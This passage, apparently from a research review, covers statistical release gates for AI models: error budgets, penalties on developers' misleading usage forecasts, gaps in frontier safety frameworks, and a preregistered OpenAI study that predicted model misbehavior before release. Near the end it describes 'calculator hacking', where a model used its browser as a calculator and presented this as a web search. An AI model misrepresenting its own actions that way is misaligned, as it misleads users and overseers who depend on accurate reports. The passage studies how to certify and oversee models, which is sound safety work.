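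Pollanen also proposes a way to certify a gate without assuming a correlation. The reviewer runs the gate on models already known to be safe or unsafe, puts an upper limit on its false-approval rate and a lower limit on its power, and combines these with the ratio of unsafe to safe candidates. This is a mixed design because it uses measured error rates to support a claim about the share of releases that are safe. But to certify the 99% target for a gate known to pass at least 30% of safe models, the reviewer would need about 221,000 independently trained unsafe models, even if none of them passed, and nobody has that many. The 2,995-trial test can be so much smaller because it defines "unsafe" by the rate it measures.

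Pollanen takes the mix of candidates as given. That's reasonable for a team screening its own models, but outside applicants would consider the gate when deciding whether to apply. Their costs then limit the share of false approvals, even if the mix is unknown.

A regulator could combine the two approaches more simply by requiring a model to pass a test with a capped size, then refusing any passing model whose posterior probability of being unsafe is too high. The extra refusals can only lower an unsafe model's chance of approval, so they preserve deterrence, though they also turn away some safe models. Using a low posterior probability to approve a model that failed the test would bring back the commitment problem.

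### Error budgets and penalties for bad forecasts

AI developers change their models often, so a single 5% test may become dozens of 5% tests. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) compares three ways of handling a system that its developer withdraws and resubmits 24 times. The first halves the test's size each time, so the sizes never add up to more than 5%. The second uses the same 5% test every time. The third, α-investing, gives the developer an error budget that shrinks with each failed application and grows with each certification.

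In the simulation, the limit is a 5% failure rate and each test has 400 trials. Acceptable versions fail 2% of the time. About three in ten versions are exactly at the limit and should not pass.

| Rule | Acceptable versions certified | Chance of at least one false certification | Marginal false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 21% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Same 5% test | 94% | 23% | 1.6% |
| α-investing | 92% | 34% | 2.7% |

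The last column approximates the share of certifications that are false. It divides the expected number of false certifications by the expected number of all certifications plus 0.95. α-investing guarantees that this ratio stays below 5% whatever the mix of versions, so it limits something like a posterior without using a prior. deVadoss suggests this may be what a regulator cares about.

In this simulation, however, the plain 5% test does better than α-investing in every column. The guarantee is useful when most versions are bad. If all 24 versions were exactly at the limit, the plain test's rate in the last column would be about 47%.

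Neither guarantee is enough for deterrence. deVadoss would let a company divide a fixed error budget among its products, because the company knows where certification is most valuable. The company could then use the whole 5% on an unsafe model worth $10 billion, although the deterrence level for that model is only 0.1% when the test costs $10 million.

The paper deals with misreporting separately. Before the test, the developer forecasts what its system will be used for, and the reviewer tests it on that mix. Suppose a system fails in 1% of simple tasks and 10% of difficult ones, and real use is split evenly between the two. The true failure rate is 5.5%, above the 5% limit. If the developer forecasts 80% simple tasks, the failure rate on the tested mix is 2.8%, and the chance of certification at the paper's 2.5% level rises from under 1% to about 55%.

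deVadoss would penalize the developer using a quadratic score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what each real use turns out to be. The expected penalty is lowest for an honest forecast. However, no finite penalty makes every developer completely honest. A small lie raises the chance of certification roughly in proportion to its size, while the penalty rises with its square, so a small enough lie still pays. In the paper's simulated cases, the chance of certifying a system that should fail drops from 46% without a penalty to 0.2% when the penalty's weight is ten times the value of certification.

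The model leaves out the developer's decision to apply. No forecast can predict each individual use, so under this score an honest developer with the half-and-half system expects to pay half the penalty's weight, or five times what certification is worth, and would not apply. The regulator could avoid this by charging only for the squared gap between the forecast mix and the overall mix of actual use. The incentive to be honest would be the same, and an honest developer would pay almost nothing once there was plenty of use to measure. The regulator would still need some idea of what certification is worth, as with the penalty for failing in the previous section.

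deVadoss also wants to score the evaluator. The auditor secretly picks a random sample of real uses before they happen and checks them afterwards, so the system can't tell which ones count. The same sample shows how far the evaluator's certified failure rate was from the truth. All of the paper's evidence comes from simulations, and the scheme needs an independent auditor who can see real use.

### What developers and laws commit to

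Developers' published safety frameworks, which describe how a company will manage catastrophic risks, would be the natural place to state an error rate or an acceptable posterior. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies. None expressed its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity, or set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a limit on how often attempts to get around them succeed.

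OpenAI's framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's figures were more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion. A reviewer can't use either definition to decide when to refuse a model without also knowing what probability of that harm is acceptable.

OpenAI and Anthropic also allowed themselves to judge their safeguards partly by what competitors were doing. This makes the standard a poor deterrent, because employees who want to release an unsafe model can hope that a rival will release a riskier one and the standard will loosen. These findings describe the frameworks as of late 2025, and companies revise them often, so later versions may have different requirements.

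Developers' reports on new models have similar gaps. In a preliminary review of nine such disclosures, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials, and none of the disclosures gave the strength of the relationship between trials. Anthropic, for instance, reported four bad prompts out of 328 for Claude 2 but sampled five answers to each prompt, so readers can't tell what share of the answers were harmful. Without these details, outsiders can't calculate the test's size or a posterior.

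The laws covered by these papers don't supply the missing numbers. According to deVadoss, the EU AI Act's conformity assessment for high-risk systems doesn't specify how confident anyone must be in a certificate or what share of certified systems may be unacceptable. Stelling and colleagues explain that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for a risk management framework from developers, and that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. Even if every failed test led to that fine, the deterrence level for a $10 billion release would rise only from 0.1% to 0.11%. The thresholds reported for Anthropic's draft US bill also describe the size of the harm, not an acceptable rate of wrong decisions.

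### A preregistered error rate at OpenAI

One developer has published an explicit error rate for a safety claim, but it ran the test after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply, and used the results to predict how often it would misbehave. They publicly registered their hypotheses and tests before GPT-5.4 came out.

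One hypothesis was that the released model would show no new type of misbehavior in more than about 0.003% of replies. The test works much like a release gate, since the data have to overturn the claim that such a problem exists. In a sample of about 700,000 replies, a problem at that rate would appear 20 times on average, and the probability of it appearing fewer than ten times is only 0.5%. The researchers assumed that there were at most ten new types and that their audit would find any type that appeared at least ten times. The audit found no new types, and under these assumptions the chance of missing one that common was at most 10 × 0.5% = 5%.

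The 5% figure is reliable only if the assumption about the audit holds. The researchers support that assumption with one example, a fairly common problem that their method would have found before release. In this problem, called "calculator hacking", an earlier model used its browser as a calculator and presented this as a web search.

The other two tests compared the predictions with simpler forecasts. The predictions did not beat the assumption that each type of misbehavior would stay as common as it was in the previous model (p = 0.66). They did beat forecasts based on deliberately difficult prompts, initially with p = 0.006. The researchers then corrected a mistake that had made those forecasts look worse than they were, which raised the p-value to 0.047. They had already seen the outcomes by then, so they don't count the corrected result as confirmation. Readers can see what changed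 and when because the registration is public, which is a modest form of commitment for a company that tests its own models.

The study also shows an error that neither a capped error rate nor a posterior would catch. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. If a release gate had set the limit at 10 per 100,000 and used 100,000 simulated replies, a model at the limit would have produced two or fewer cases only 0.3% of the time, so a result of two would have passed even a strict test. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. More simulated replies would have made the wrong answer look more certain, and a posterior based on them would also have been wrong.
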